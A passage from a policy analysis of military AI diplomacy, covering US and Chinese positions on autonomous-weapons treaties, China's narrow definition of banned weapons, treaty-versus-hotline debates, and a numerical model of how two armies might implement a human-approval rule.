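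China and the United States also agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three leaders set no date and made no arms-control commitments.

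### Culture, advantage or wording

Military culture does not seem to determine these positions, because countries with similar command traditions don't tend to agree. New Zealand, Belgium and the United States all teach mission command, but New Zealand and Belgium were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, while the United States resisted them. So did Russia, which has a tradition of detailed command.

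Culture also changes too slowly to explain the timing:

| Statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

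The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. The American officer corps was much the same in all three years, but the president changed in 2025. In its AI plan, the Trump administration complains that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulations, as Grantland and colleagues report.

Strategic advantage explains more of countries' positions on a treaty than organizational culture does. The United States and Russia are developing these weapons and want to remain free to use them, whereas the seven countries that proposed negotiations have less to give up. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013. It faces a richer rival, India, which voted against the 2023 resolution. American opposition to a binding treaty also predates Trump. The Biden administration argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous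 weapons and preferred voluntary commitments, which would have required little change from the Pentagon because its own directive already called for human judgment.

China's position depends more on wording. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
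- Nobody can stop them once they start.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing that an army would want. The Zaporizhzhia drones seem to have had the first three, since an operator could not recall them after launch. But their software searched for particular kinds of targets, and there is no evidence that they learned in flight. On this reading they would be acceptable, as would any weapon that an operator could shut down.

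This definition lets China support a ban while giving up very little. China's support is therefore better explained by strategic advantage than by a cultural attachment to human control, although the People's Liberation Army's newspaper has consistently asserted the commander's authority. The definition also limits what a forecaster can infer from a Chinese signature, because China could sign a treaty that uses it and still field everything that counts as an autonomous weapon under the American directive.

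Wording may also explain China's behaviour on nuclear weapons. The 2024 REAIM blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, a phrase that could cover early warning. China did not endorse the blueprint, but two months later it accepted the narrower statement with Biden. The setting had also changed, from a summit of dozens of countries to a meeting of two leaders, so the wording may not have been the reason.

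Diplomats and political leaders choose a country's position on arms control, but officers carry out the rules, so the country's vote at the United Nations is weak evidence of how its radar crews behave.

### A treaty or practical measures

Supporters of a treaty argue that states should agree on a clear prohibition before autonomous weapons become common. A prohibition would give officers a reason to refuse unlawful orders and companies a reason to refuse contracts. It could also make restraint safer, because a navy has less reason to switch to automatic fire if it expects its rival not to. Russia can block a treaty within the CCW, so some supporters, including the Future of Life Institute in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), want to take the issue elsewhere.

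After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel landmines, a group of states negotiated the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside it, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not. Critics of a new treaty on military AI expect that the countries that most need limits would likewise stay out. Supporters reply that a treaty can influence countries that never join, since several American presidents restricted landmines anyway.

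Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They had accepted the ban for years, so the threat seems to have outweighed any habits the treaty had created. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, and members could break it faster than the landmine ban because they might need only new software.

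Practical measures can start without Russia's consent and without a definition of autonomy. A communication channel for AI incidents could help if a Chinese and an American drone exchanged fire. To slow escalation, two navies could also agree that their drones will stop after one shot and wait.

Treaty supporters object that governments can abandon voluntary promises without penalty, as the United States did when it stopped endorsing REAIM's declarations. Talks about procedures can also become an excuse for delay. This objection is more convincing against general declarations than against hotlines and specific rules of encounter, which both sides have an interest in keeping as long as neither wants an accidental war. Hotlines and rules of encounter would do little for people in Ukraine or Gaza, where the armies are attacking on purpose. Limits on targets and areas seem more useful there,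 because investigators can compare them with what the weapons hit.

### One rule, two armies

Two hypothetical armies sign a treaty that requires a person to decide on each attack on a crewed vehicle, using current information about that vehicle. In Army A, superiors punish delays and expect officers to follow the AI system's output. In Army B, superiors punish wrongful attacks and let officers refuse a target.

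During a five-hour battle, each army's software proposes 40 attacks an hour, or 200 in all, and 20 of them are mistakes. A real check takes six minutes, so one officer can do ten an hour. We assume that a check catches any mistake, that officers choose at random which proposals to check, and that they approve the rest unchecked.

Before the treaty, Army A's software attacked unless someone stopped it, and its crews properly checked a tenth of the attacks it proposed. To comply, Army A puts one officer in charge of approvals. Army B already had one officer approving attacks, but it reads the treaty's word "decide" as requiring a real check, so it adds two more officers.

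| | Army A before | Army A after | Army B before | Army B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority of the AI | Acts unless vetoed | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends |
| Share of proposals checked | 10% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Mistaken attacks | 18 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Army A changed its formal rules by giving up automatic attacks, but its mistakes fall by only three. Army B's mistakes fall by ten with no change to its formal rules. Both could show inspectors a human approval for all 200 attacks. Inspectors would learn more from the timing of the approvals, because three-quarters of Army A's would be almost instant, compared with a quarter of Army B's.

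Negotiators could close this gap by limiting each officer to ten approvals an hour. Army A would then need four officers to keep up its pace, and Army B would need one more than it has. If both complied, neither would make any mistaken attacks under these assumptions, but Army A might refuse to sign.

Under the looser rule, the two armies make a total of 20 mistaken attacks. If only Army B accepts the stricter rule, they make 18, all by Army A. If Army B also refuses because it doesn't want to fight under a limit its enemy rejects, the total returns to 33. So if Army A is certain to refuse, the stricter rule leads to fewer mistaken attacks on average only if Army B is at least 87 percent likely to accept it alone.

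The armies might also differ only because Army A lacks trained officers, not because of culture. Its government could test this by paying for four trained officers. If commanders still left one officer to approve everything, a shortage of staff would no longer explain the difference.
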